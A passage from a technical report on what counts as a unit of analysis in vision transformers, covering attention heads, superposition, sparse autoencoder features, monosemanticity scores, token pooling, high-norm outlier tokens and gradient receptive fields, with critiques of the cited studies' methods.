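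Many heads, however, had no single theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that some may have no coherent role, the pool may have lacked the right sentences, or some heads may make sense only in combination. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) later compared six CLIP-like models and found that heads in larger models were generally easier to interpret.

### Head specialisation in recent ViTs

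Text labels depend on CLIP's shared space with language. In *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether heads separate objects from backgrounds. For each head, they added up the attention each patch received, then computed the probability that a random object patch received more than a random background patch. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 count as equally specialised, so they took the larger of the probability and its complement, and averaged this over heads, layers and images. A score of 0.5 means no separation.

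A 32-layer ViT in which every token could attend to every other scored 0.606. A second 32-layer ViT, trained under the same conditions but with attention confined to separate windows in 28 of its layers, scored 0.577. Among 16 public vision models, the 11 with full attention averaged about 0.631 and the five with windows averaged 0.585, and every full-attention model scored higher than every windowed one.

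The difference between the two designs looks reliable, but the absolute scores are low, and two things inflate them somewhat. First, the score can't fall below 0.5 for any image, so a head that favoured objects in half the images and backgrounds in the rest would still count as specialised, although He, Li and colleagues show heatmaps in which heads keep the same preference across images. Second, a head that always attended to the middle of the picture would separate objects from backgrounds reasonably well, because photographers tend to put objects there.

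In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) took a ViT trained with DINOv2's method and averaged its last-layer attention maps over ImageNet's validation images. Most of the 16 heads concentrated around the centre. An average map can hide specialisation by content, since a head that attended to dogs wherever they appeared would also look central on average. But it does show that these heads did not specialise in different parts of the image.

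Nozawa and colleagues trained attention heads to spread out over different positions in an image. During training, they drew a random box in each image, kept only the heads that attended most to it, and rewarded the network when its output matched the output for the cropped box alone. How far heads specialise therefore depends on the training objective as well as the architecture.

The strongest causal evidence concerns position. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) studied ViTs with rotary encoding, where the rotations are the only source of information about a patch's location. They switched off all the rotations in the first six blocks and restored them in the last six, which rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure. They then repeated the experiment with one head's rotations kept off throughout.

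Most of the important heads rebuilt information about either rows or columns. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, leaving out head 6 reduced row recovery by 5.2 percentage points and column recovery by 0.1. Leaving out head 2 of DINOv3 reduced column recovery by 9.3 points and row recovery by 0.9. But one DINOv3 head affected both about equally, and the top head of a smaller ViT had no clear effect on either.

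"Head 6" here means the head numbered 6 in each of the last six blocks. The order of heads within each block is arbitrary, so only their number connects these six heads. The experiment shows that much of the rebuilding happens in a few of these arbitrary groups of six, but not which heads in each group are responsible. Mannes and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing single heads in single blocks.

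### Shared jobs and redundant heads

The main objection to treating heads as units is that one head can do several jobs and several heads can share one job. The position experiment supports both points. One DINOv3 head served both rows and columns, and apart from that head, the top-ranked heads were not much more important than the next ones. With the early rotations off, removing the top head's later rotations reduced ImageNet accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points in three models, compared with 3.4 to 6.5 for the runner-up. With the early rotations intact, removing the top head's later rotations reduced accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, so a removal experiment on the normal network would have made this head seem almost unimportant.

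Theory also predicts redundancy. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) sets out to explain why heads specialise in stages while many stay redundant. In its simplified model of attention, no head specialises at the start of training, and then different heads align with different signals one after another.

*Head Pursuit* (2025) reports similar overlap in the language model inside LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images. Intervening on a small set of heads disrupted image classification on most of the datasets but had little effect on a dataset of textures. Datasets with related content tended to depend on the same heads. These heads process image patches but belong to a language model, so the result is only weak evidence about ViTs.

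A head can serve several functions because the 64 dimensions of its output can carry different information at once. Basile and colleagues trace specialised roles to a few principal components of a head's output. On this view, "the colour head" is a head whose output varies largely with colour, and its remaining dimensions may carry other information.

### A cell, a group of cells or a pathway

Like a recorded neuron, an attention head has a fixed identity within a trained network. But it has no single output and no threshold of its own, so the comparison with a single cell fails at the first test for a unit.

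A group of 64 cells better matches the amount of information a head carries. But a head's value coordinates are arbitrary, unlike the spikes of individual cells. They are more like recordings from 64 electrodes that each pick up a different mixture of the same cells, with no way to recover the original signals. An analyst can still ask which images produce similar outputs from the head as a whole, as long as the comparison uses the written vectors $o_iW_O$.

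An attention head is most comparable to a neural pathway, a bundle of fibres that carries signals from one set of cells to another. Neuroscientists describe a pathway by where it starts, where it ends, what it carries and what an animal loses when it is cut. Attention weights, the vectors a head writes and removal experiments provide the same information about a head. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a pathway always connects the same places, while a head's sources depend on the image.

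Like a nerve tract, an attention head need not have one preferred orientation, because different directions in its output may prefer different angles. An analyst can still show a ViT striped patterns and plot a tuning curve for the head's output at one token along one direction, but the curve describes only that direction.

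## Superposition and learned directions as units

An analyst who interprets single directions instead of the network's own coordinates needs a way to choose those directions. Most researchers look for the directions a network uses to represent separate properties of the image. If there are more of these properties than coordinates, no choice of axes can give each property its own axis.

Elhage and colleagues call this superposition. They assume that a network represents *features*, properties of the input such as the presence of a dog's snout, as directions. If feature $f$ has direction $w_f$ and is present with strength $a_f$, the activation vector is

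$$x=\sum_f a_f\,w_f$$

Superposition means that this sum has more features than $x$ has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up a little of others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition in large networks is a hypothesis.

### Five features in two dimensions

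One experiment in "Toy Models of Superposition" trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

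Some arithmetic shows why absence matters. Take five unit vectors 72 degrees apart. Neighbours have a dot product of cos 72° = 0.309, and the other pairs have −0.809. To read feature $j$, take the dot product with its direction, subtract 0.309 to cancel the interference from a neighbour, and apply ReLU:

$$r_j=\max(0,\ w_j\cdot x-0.309)$$

| Features present | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ |
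| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, it reads 0.691 instead of 1, which rescaling can fix, and the other four correctly read zero. Two neighbouring features present together are also both recovered. But when features 1 and 3 are both present, each cancels most of the other and reads zero, while feature 2, which is absent, reads 0.309. No readout could distinguish this from feature 2 being present alone at a strength of 0.618, because $w_1+w_3$ is exactly $0.618\,w_2$.

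Superposition therefore works only if features rarely occur together. With five features, each present half the time independently of the others, two or more occur together in 81% of inputs. This falls to 8% if each feature is present 10% of the time, and to 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time.

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.04 in magnitude. Sparsity still matters because interference grows with the number of features present at once. With 50 features of strength 1, the interference on any one reading would typically be about 0.25.

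### Why privileged axes can still be polysemantic

Suppose now that the network applies a ReLU to one axis of the two-dimensional space, which makes that axis privileged. The resulting neuron responds to every feature whose direction lies within 90 degrees of the axis. Two or three of the five directions always fall in that half circle, however we turn the pentagon, so the neuron is polysemantic even though its axis is privileged.

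A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition, however. The earlier example had only two features in two dimensions, so there was no superposition, yet a rotation was enough to make channel 1 respond to both horizontal and vertical stripes. We should expect residual-stream channels to be polysemantic for this reason alone. GELU fixes the axes of MLP neurons, so superposition is a more plausible explanation for polysemantic neurons such as the CLIP neuron that responds to yachts and cabriolets.

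### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If features are rare, an analyst may be able to recover their directions from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this. The analyst first collects activation vectors from a trained ViT, leaves the ViT unchanged, and trains the SAE to reconstruct each vector from a few directions. For a vector $x$ with $d$ numbers,

$$z=\sigma\big((x-b)W_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=zW_{\text{dec}}+b$$

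Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a $d$ by $m$ matrix, $W_{\text{dec}}$ is $m$ by $d$, and $b$ is a learned vector. The number of SAE features, $m$, is usually larger than $d$, and the ratio $m/d$ is called the expansion factor. In the simplest version, $\sigma$ is ReLU and training minimises

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, which drives most of the $z_k$ to zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and instead keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some images can have more active features than others. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested groups of features. The smallest group must reconstruct the vector as well as it can, and larger groups refine the result.

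The unit is now SAE feature $k$, and $z_k$ is its response. Column $k$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern the feature responds to, and row $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Like an MLP neuron, the feature has one response per token.

SAE features avoid the main problem with channels because they depend on the arrangement of the activation vectors, not on the axes in which the software stores them. If we rotate the residual stream by $R$, we can replace $b$ by $bR$, $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $W_{\text{dec}}R$ and $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $R^{\top}W_{\text{enc}}$, and every $z_k$ and the training objective stay the same.

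A low loss doesn't mean that the SAE has found the right features. If a TopK SAE has the five correct pentagon directions and $K=1$, then for an input with features 1 and 3 each at strength 1, it activates only feature 2, at 0.618, and reconstructs the vector perfectly. The penalised version has the same problem, because its penalty term is 2 for the true answer and only 0.618 for the wrong one.

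### The monosemanticity score

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether SAE features in CLIP respond to one thing. They trained SAEs on the class token of a large CLIP ViT, at four layers and at the final output, and scored each unit by how similar the images that activate it are:

1. Rescale the unit's responses over a large set of images so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the result for image $n$ $\tilde{a}_n$.
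2. Run every image through a separate reference network, usually DINOv2, and compute the cosine similarity $s_{nm}$ between the outputs for each pair.
3. Average the similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde{a}_n\tilde{a}_m}$$

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A unit that responded to few images could then never score near 1, as some did, so the version above is probably what they computed.)

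The ranges below cover all five places in the network, two types of SAE, and expansion factors from 1 to 64.

| Monosemanticity score | Without an SAE | With an SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average unit, DINOv2 as reference | 0.0135 | 0.03 to 0.23 |
| Best unit, DINOv2 as reference | 0.01 | 0.57 to 1.00 |
| Average unit, CLIP as reference | 0.48 | 0.52 to 0.63 |
| Best unit, CLIP as reference | 0.50 | 0.80 to 1.00 |

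The average scores are more informative than the best scores, because an SAE with an expansion factor of 64 has 65,536 features that could score highly, while the layer has only 1,024 units. Extra width doesn't explain all of the improvement. Even when an SAE was no wider than the final output it replaced, about 90% of its features scored higher than the original units.

Pach and colleagues also checked the score against human judgement. They showed people the 16 most activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such pairs, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was above 90% when the two scores differed by more than 0.5, but only 56% when they differed by less than 0.1. In layer 11, the average SAE feature scored only 0.03 to 0.06, and people would hardly notice the difference between it and the original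 units.

For its units "without an SAE", the paper used either the 1,024 channels of the residual stream at the class token or the 768 numbers of the final output. It calls these units neurons, but the comparison did not include MLP neurons. Under the rotation argument, there is no reason to expect either set of units to be monosemantic.

The score also puts channels at a disadvantage because their responses are spread over many images. Suppose a channel responds at full strength to 10 koala photographs and at half strength to 990 other photographs. Suppose also that any two koala photographs have a similarity of 0.9 and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. The channel scores about 0.01 because the other pairs far outnumber the koala pairs. An SAE feature that responds only to the 10 koala photographs scores 0.9, although both units have the same top images.

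This seems to have happened in the experiment. The channels' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.0003 with DINOv2 as the reference, and with CLIP they all moved to around 0.48. We would expect this if each score were close to the average similarity between two arbitrary images. The low scores are partly fair, because a channel that varies over all images is less selective. But to measure how much the learned directions contribute, one would have to score channels and random directions after also setting all but their strongest responses to zero.

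*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) examined how the choice of reference network affects monosemanticity scores. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in BLIP2, another vision-language model, and 0.07 in a DINOv3 model. The same SAEs scored highest with CLIP as the reference and lowest with DINOv3, so scores from different reference networks are not comparable.

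One proposed score for SAE features needs no reference network. Each image gets a list of the SAE features whose activation exceeds their average. The score for a given feature compares pairs of images that activate it, dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on either. A feature for bird wings should score well, because images with wings also tend to activate features for beaks and feathers. One feature that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored only 0.05, although its monosemanticity score was about 0.3, higher than that of a less mixed feature.

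This score depends on sparsity as well. Two images that share a single feature score 1/19, or 0.05, if each activates ten features, but 1/127 if each activates 64. It is most useful for comparing features within one SAE. (The DINOv3 model in this study was also a convolutional version, so only part of the evidence concerns ViTs.)

Tests on images with known contents would avoid both problems. However, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that synthetic scenes lack the visual richness of photographs, which may limit what they can show about larger SAEs.

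### Blind ratings of 2025

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked human raters whether SAE features and "raw neurons" were interpretable. They trained TopK SAEs on all tokens in the residual stream at each layer of a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2, then drew 640 units per layer at random from a mixture of features and neurons. Raters saw the patches and images that activated each unit most, without being told which kind of unit it was, and answered yes (1), maybe (0.5) or no (0).

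Both the researchers and 16 students with no background in the field rated SAE features as significantly more interpretable than raw neurons at every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers than at either end. Some features there responded to things that are hard to recognise at a glance, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point.

This is better evidence than an automatic score, because it doesn't depend on a reference network and the raters were blind to the type of unit. But the paper doesn't define "raw neurons". They were most likely residual stream channels, since the SAEs take the residual stream as input. If so, the experiment shows that SAE features are easier to interpret than arbitrary axes, which is a weaker result than showing that they are easier to interpret than a layer's 3,072 MLP neurons.

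Kim and colleagues then labelled 200 features per layer in each of the three models, for a total of about 6,600. Early features responded mostly to colours and lines, and later ones to objects and other meaningful content. One first-layer feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell within a single patch. A feature a few layers later responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The labelling categories included "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable", so an SAE does not guarantee that each unit has one meaning.

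They also compared image-classification circuits made of each kind of unit. Averaged over circuit sizes, SAE features reproduced 94.1%, 85.1% and 82.3% of the preference for the correct class in the supervised ViT, DINOv2 and CLIP, while neurons reproduced 61.4%, 42.8% and 32.4%. The baseline raises the same doubt here, especially since Arora and colleagues found that the size of a circuit in a language model depends heavily on which values count as neurons.

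### Features change with the size of the dictionary

The rows of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary, whose size the analyst chooses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs in language models find a unique and complete list of basic features. They showed that the lists were incomplete by combining features from different SAEs, a method they call stitching. They also trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary and found that features from a large SAE often split into combinations of features from a smaller one.

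The SAE training objective encourages combined features. Suppose "red" and "round" have perpendicular directions of length 1. If an SAE represents a red, round object with both features, the penalty on their activations is 2. If it has room for a "red and round" feature that points halfway between them, the penalty is only 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the combined feature counts as one of the $K$ active features instead of two. A larger dictionary can thus replace two general features with a more specific one, even though the ViT has not changed.

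Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for canonical units by other methods or choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Under the second option, larger dictionaries should separate finer categories. Pach and colleagues found some evidence for this in a Matryoshka SAE trained on photographs of plants and animals. For each feature, they measured the depth of the branch in the tree of life shared by the species that activate it, with greater depth meaning closer relation. The average depth was 3.33 in the smallest group of features, 2.92 in the next, and 4.06 in the largest. Depth roughly increases with group size, as expected, though the smallest group had only three features.

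If a "red" feature can become "red and round" in a larger SAE, then a figure such as "12% of features respond to colour" depends on the chosen dictionary as well as the ViT. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds that SAEs have hidden polysemanticity and redundancy, which would distort such counts further. Anyone who reports these counts should repeat them for several dictionary sizes.

### Features change with the random seed

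Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same ViT activations, can also learn different features. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 four times, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs was as high as possible. Identical features would score 1, and these scored around 0.5.

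This is far above chance, since the best match to a given direction among 10,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a similarity of only about 0.14. But it is low for something meant to play the role of a neuron. As a first approximation, Fel and colleagues take it to mean that half the features recur and half are new. The average would be the same if every feature had turned by 60 degrees, so the distribution of the similarities matters too. In one of their examples, the second most important feature for recognising a rabbit had no good counterpart in another run, where its closest match had a similarity of 0.58.

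Their remedy restricts where the dictionary can point. In an ordinary SAE, each direction is free. In an archetypal SAE, each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors:

$$D=WA,\qquad W_{ki}\ge 0,\quad \sum_i W_{ki}=1$$

where the rows of $A$ are activation vectors from the ViT and the rows of $D$ are the dictionary's directions. This keeps the directions inside the cloud of data and leaves training fewer arbitrary choices. A relaxed version allows small departures from the cloud. According to Fel and colleagues, the method is about as stable as older techniques for learning dictionaries and still reconstructs as well as standard SAEs.

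Other researchers can find the same unit again only if it is stable, but stability doesn't show that the unit is the right one, because a method could make the same mistake on every run. Fel and colleagues therefore also tested whether their dictionaries recover the directions that a classifier uses and whether they can separate artificial mixtures of images. They report better results than with other SAEs. Conversely, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee that its features are reproducible, so low reconstruction error does not remove the need to train the SAE several times.

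The looser standard used for cells, which requires only that a type recur, is easier to meet. Kim and colleagues found curve features and position features in all three of their ViTs, which were trained in quite different ways. A change of seed can invalidate a claim about "feature 1,204" without invalidating a claim about a type of feature.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's features don't add up to the full activation vector. In the main experiments of Pach and colleagues, the features explained 64 to 79% of the variance. Allowing more features to be active increases the explained variance but makes each feature less selective. In one SAE, raising the limit $K$ from 1 to 50 increased the explained variance from 31.3% to 74.9% and reduced the average monosemanticity score from 0.37 to 0.07.

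Kim and colleagues chose SAEs that left less than 15% of the squared length of the vectors unexplained. They also kept the unexplained part in their circuits as an extra unit, so that later layers could still use it. This is reasonable for studying circuits, but the extra unit has no interpretation, and it appeared to contribute significantly between some layers in the circuit for recognising a Granny Smith apple.

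An SAE with a small average reconstruction error could still miss the property under study. An SAE trained on photographs might reconstruct the ViT's activations well for photographs but badly for striped test patterns. If few of its features responded to stripes, the ViT might still represent stripes in the part of the activations that the SAE discards. An analyst can check for this by measuring the reconstruction error on the test patterns.

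### The feature belongs to the analyst's model

An MLP neuron's threshold is part of the ViT, but an SAE feature's threshold belongs to a separate network that the analyst added, and no layer of the ViT uses the feature's activation $z_k$. Suppose a feature in a TopK SAE has a value of 2.0 before selection. It stays active if the $K$th largest value is 1.5, but becomes zero if another object in the image raises that value to 2.5, even if the activation vector changes very little along the feature's direction. In a tuning curve, the drop would look like suppression of a neuron, although the SAE's selection rule produced it.

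Interventions can partly show whether a network uses a direction found by an SAE. It does if changing the activation vector along that direction changes the output in the way the feature's label predicts. Kim and colleagues found a graffiti feature that a ViT used to recognise freight cars. They removed this feature and one misleading feature for each of six other classes. The ViT became better at distinguishing images of the real object from images with only the misleading content (its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect), and its overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points.

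Pach and colleagues did something similar with LLaVA, which receives its images through CLIP. They raised a "pencil" feature at every token and asked for a love poem. The poem took on attributes of pencils and, when they raised the feature further, mentioned only pencils. Across many features, raising a feature increased the similarity between LLaVA's one-word description of a blank image and that feature's top images from 0.212 to 0.259. Unrelated images and words score 0.185, and matching ones score 0.283.

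These experiments support treating the directions in $W_{\text{dec}}$ as units, because the researchers intervened on those directions. They don't show that the ViT applies the SAE's threshold or its limit of $K$ active features. For a tuning curve that doesn't depend on either, an analyst can plot the value before selection, $(x-b)W_{\text{enc}}$, alongside $z_k$.

### Content that is not a single direction

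Everything so far assumes that each feature is one direction, but some properties may need more than one dimension. Hue, for example, runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. Suppose a ViT represents hue $h$ as a point on a circle, $(\cos h,\ \sin h)$. No direction in this plane is special, so the natural unit is the whole plane.

A TopK SAE with $K=1$ would still cut the circle into pieces. Each feature responds to 60 degrees of hue if the dictionary has six evenly spaced directions, and to 30 degrees if it has twelve. The larger dictionary lowers the largest squared reconstruction error from 25% to 7% of the squared length, so training favours more directions if they are available. An analyst would find sharply tuned colour units that together cover every hue, but their preferred hues and tuning widths would depend on the size of the dictionary and not on the ViT.

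A network with six separate colour features would produce the same curves. One can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the activation vectors fill the circle evenly or bunch around a few directions, and whether the number of colour units grows with dictionary size. If the vectors fill the circle, the position in the plane, which takes two numbers per token instead of one, describes the response better than any single tuning curve.

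## Token-by-channel entries, pooling and receptive fields

Channels, MLP neurons and SAE features each have one value at every token. For an image with 196 patches, an analyst can treat the values of a single channel, neuron or feature as 196 units, each with its own place in the image, or combine them into one. This choice determines whether a unit has anything like a V1 cell's receptive field.

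### One channel or 196 copies

In a convolutional network the choice hardly matters. The network applies the same filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the responses. If $y_c(p;\,I)$ is the value of filter $c$ at position $p$ for image $I$, and $S_tI$ is the image shifted by $t$ pixels, then

$$y_c(p;\,S_tI)=y_c(p-t;\,I)$$

apart from effects at the edges and from layers that skip positions. An experimenter who has mapped one copy of the filter has mapped them all.

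A ViT starts out in almost the same way. Before the first block, a channel's value at a patch is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels plus one number from the position embedding. The 196 entries of a channel therefore apply the same filter and differ only by a constant. But the constant matters once the value passes through a nonlinearity. Suppose a stimulus adds between 0 and 2 to an MLP neuron's input, and the position embedding adds 1 at one patch and −2 at another. After GELU, the neuron responds clearly to the stimulus at the first patch, where its output ranges from 0.84 to 3.00, but barely at the second, where its output stays between −0.17 and 0.

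Without position embeddings, the copies would be even more alike than in a convolutional network, because shuffling the patches would only shuffle the tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that nearby patches have similar position embeddings, so copies at neighbouring patches probably differ less than copies far apart.

An early convolutional unit depends on a small window, so if an object moves together with its immediate surroundings, the response moves with it. Attention lets a ViT token take in information from the whole image, with weights that depend on the image, so if an object moves across a fixed background, the response to it can change as well as move. The response can also depend on where the object falls on the patch grid. For example, the L-shaped corner feature that Kim and colleagues found disappears if a small shift splits the corner between two patches.

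ViTs with rotary position encoding are closer to convolutional networks, because their attention scores depend on the distance between two patches and not on where the pair is in the image. Information about absolute position can then enter only through the image's borders.

To test how alike the copies are, an analyst can shift a set of photographs by one patch and correlate each entry's old values with its neighbour's new ones. If the correlation is high, it is reasonable to call the channel one unit with many copies. If it is low, each entry needs its own receptive field and tuning curve.

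In late layers, how closely a token corresponds to its own image patch depends partly on how the ViT was trained. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared final-block tokens with input patches, using a similarity score that does not change when the channels are rotated. In ViTs that classify with the class token, tokens from the interior of the image were most similar to their own patches, while tokens at the edge also resembled other edge patches. This localisation was much weaker in a ViT trained to classify from the average of all tokens.

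They also trained a simple classifier on single tokens. In the ViT trained with averaging, one token from the last layer worked about as well as all of them together, so the late tokens seem to hold much the same global information. In the ViT trained with a class token, single patch tokens did poorly. Treating a late channel as one unit is therefore much easier to justify in a ViT trained with averaging than in one trained with a class token.

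### Position detectors

Some units respond to location itself. Kim and colleagues searched for them by averaging each SAE feature's activation at each patch over many images. In early layers they found features active in a particular row, column or patch. Position features in deeper layers had more diffuse maps, probably because attention had mixed the positional information. Together, the position features covered the entire patch grid.

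The 196 copies of a position detector are not interchangeable. A map of a unit's activation over the tokens is also not the same as its receptive field. For example, a position detector might be active throughout the third row of tokens whatever the image contains. Its activation map would have a clear band, but its receptive field would be empty because changing the pixels has no effect on its value.

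Averaging such a feature over tokens gives nearly the same number for every image. Kim and colleagues nevertheless averaged over tokens when they built their circuits, because many tokens carry similar features and averaging made the calculation about 200 times faster. This is sensible for explaining a classification, but it removes information about where a feature was active.

### Averages, maxima and the class token

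The most common ways to get one number per image are to average a channel over the patches, take its largest value, or read it at the class token. (Some orientation experiments average over tokens, while some brain comparisons keep all 197 × 768 entries.)

An average over patches combines the strength of a response with the area it covers. If a channel has the value 5 on ten patches that contain a bird and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.26. A faint texture that gives 0.3 on every patch has a higher average. The maximum is 5 for the bird and 0.3 for the texture, but it doesn't distinguish one bird from a flock.

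Average and max pooling also behave differently when the channels are rotated. Averaging is linear, so averaging the tokens and then rotating the channels gives the same result as rotating first, but the order matters when taking the maximum. Suppose two channels have the values (3, 0) at one patch and (0, 3) at another. Their maxima are 3 and 3. The direction that weights both channels by 0.71 has the value 2.1 at both patches, so its maximum is 2.1, but applying the same weights to the two maxima gives 4.2. A rotation test on maximum responses must therefore rotate each token before pooling, because otherwise the analyst's pooling step gives the channel axes a special role.

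Using the class token avoids pooling, but the class token doesn't summarize the patches at every depth. Before the first block it is the same learned vector for every image, so a channel read there has a flat tuning curve and an empty receptive field. Raghu and colleagues compared the size of each layer's update to a token with the size of the token's existing vector. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the class token changed little in the first half of the network and a lot in the second. Patch tokens showed the opposite pattern. An analyst who reads only the class token could conclude that early layers are barely tuned, even if the patch tokens in those layers are strongly tuned.

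### High-norm tokens

In many large ViTs, a few patch tokens behave differently from the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) measured the norm (the length) of each token's final vector in DINOv2. In the largest version, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of the tokens had norms above 150, and these outliers were typically about ten times as long as the others. They separated from the other tokens around layer 15 of 40, and appeared only after a third of the training. DINOv2 models had them only at size Large and above, but a supervised ViT and a version of CLIP had them even at size Base.

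The outliers tended to appear on patches that looked like their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues then tested what a linear model could recover from the outliers.

| What the linear model predicts | Normal token | High-norm token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token's position in the image | 41.7% correct | 22.8% correct |
| The patch's pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
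| ImageNet class | 65.8% correct | 69.0% correct |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% correct | 79.1% correct |

They interpreted this as the network recycling the tokens of redundant patches, discarding their local content and using them to store information about the whole image. The ImageNet difference is small, but it was larger in a smaller DINOv2 model. For that model, *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports 84.5% from an outlier token and 73.3% from a token at the centre of the image.

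Darcet and colleagues solved the problem by adding registers to the sequence. In ViTs trained with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patches, and one register was enough to remove the visible artefacts. *Local to Contextually-Local Representations* (2025) also reports that registers help each patch token keep its positional information. Registers, like the class token, have no location in the image, so an analyst should leave them out of any average over patches.

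Jiang and colleagues traced the outliers to a few MLP neurons. In an open version of CLIP with the dimensions of ViT-B/16, the outliers appeared after the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those tokens. To test whether these neurons were the cause, the researchers copied each neuron's highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The outlier moved to that patch. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect. The researchers could also move the outliers to an extra, untrained token outside the image, and ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

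These "register neurons" show that labelling units by the patches that activate them most can be misleading. Those patches would mostly show plain background, so a reasonable label would be "sky" or "blank wall". But activating the neurons at any chosen position produces a high-norm token there, which suggests a different role. Simply switching the neurons off reduced accuracy by about 20%, so the network also needs the outliers for something.

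### Massive activations and what they do to averages

A token's norm depends on all its entries, but a single enormous one, called a massive activation, is enough to make the norm high. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes massive activations in language models as limited to a few channels and a few tokens, and says the affected channels spike together. Their location varies between networks. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found them on the class token of a small ViT, not on the patches.

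A few such entries can dominate an average. Suppose a channel has the value 200 at four of the 196 patches, and values between −1 and 1 at the others. The four outliers contribute 4.08 to the average. If the next image has only three outliers, the average falls by 1.02. Raising all 192 other patches from 0 to 1 would add only 0.98. The pooled value therefore depends mostly on the number of outliers, and the channel's tuning curve could rise or fall because changing the stimulus added or removed one.

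Striped test patterns may be especially prone to this because they can make every patch look like its neighbours, and Darcet and colleagues found outliers at such patches in photographs. Selecting images by maximum response has the same weakness, because the example channel's highest value will be at an outlier in almost every image.

Layer normalisation reduces the distortion. A token with one entry of 200 and 767 entries of around 1 has a standard deviation of about 7.3. After normalisation, but before the learned gain, the massive entry is about 27 and the others are around 0.14. The four outliers now add only 0.56 to the channel's average. Very different tokens can also give the next layer nearly the same input, because the same large entry dominates each of them after normalisation. This fits the description of sparse, almost constant vectors in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

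A safer method is to identify the outliers by their norm and compute the average with and without them. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 because DINOv2's norms fell into two clear groups, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for their CLIP model. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead labels the top 2% of tokens by norm in each model as outliers. This rule can be applied to all models, but it labels 2% of tokens as outliers even in a ViT that has no unusual tokens.

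Leaving a token out of an average is also different from removing it from the network. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that masking the massive tokens in ViTs led other tokens to develop extreme values and take over their role.

### Measuring a receptive field with gradients

In an artificial network, there is no need to map a receptive field with a moving spot of light, because one can calculate the effect of a tiny change in every pixel at once. If $r(I)$ is a unit's response to image $I$, its gradient receptive field over $N$ images is

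$$F_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial r(I_n)}{\partial I_p}\right|$$

where $I_p$ is the brightness of pixel $p$. (In a colour image, one also adds up the three colour values.) A large $F_p$ means that the response is sensitive to that pixel.

The nine-square simple cell from the start of the report has weights of 2 in the middle column and −1 in the columns on either side. When the cell is active, the derivative for each square is that square's weight. Taking absolute values gives 2 and 1, so the map covers the right squares but no longer distinguishes excitation from inhibition. Averaging the signed derivatives would keep the distinction, but in a deep network positive and negative effects from different images can cancel.

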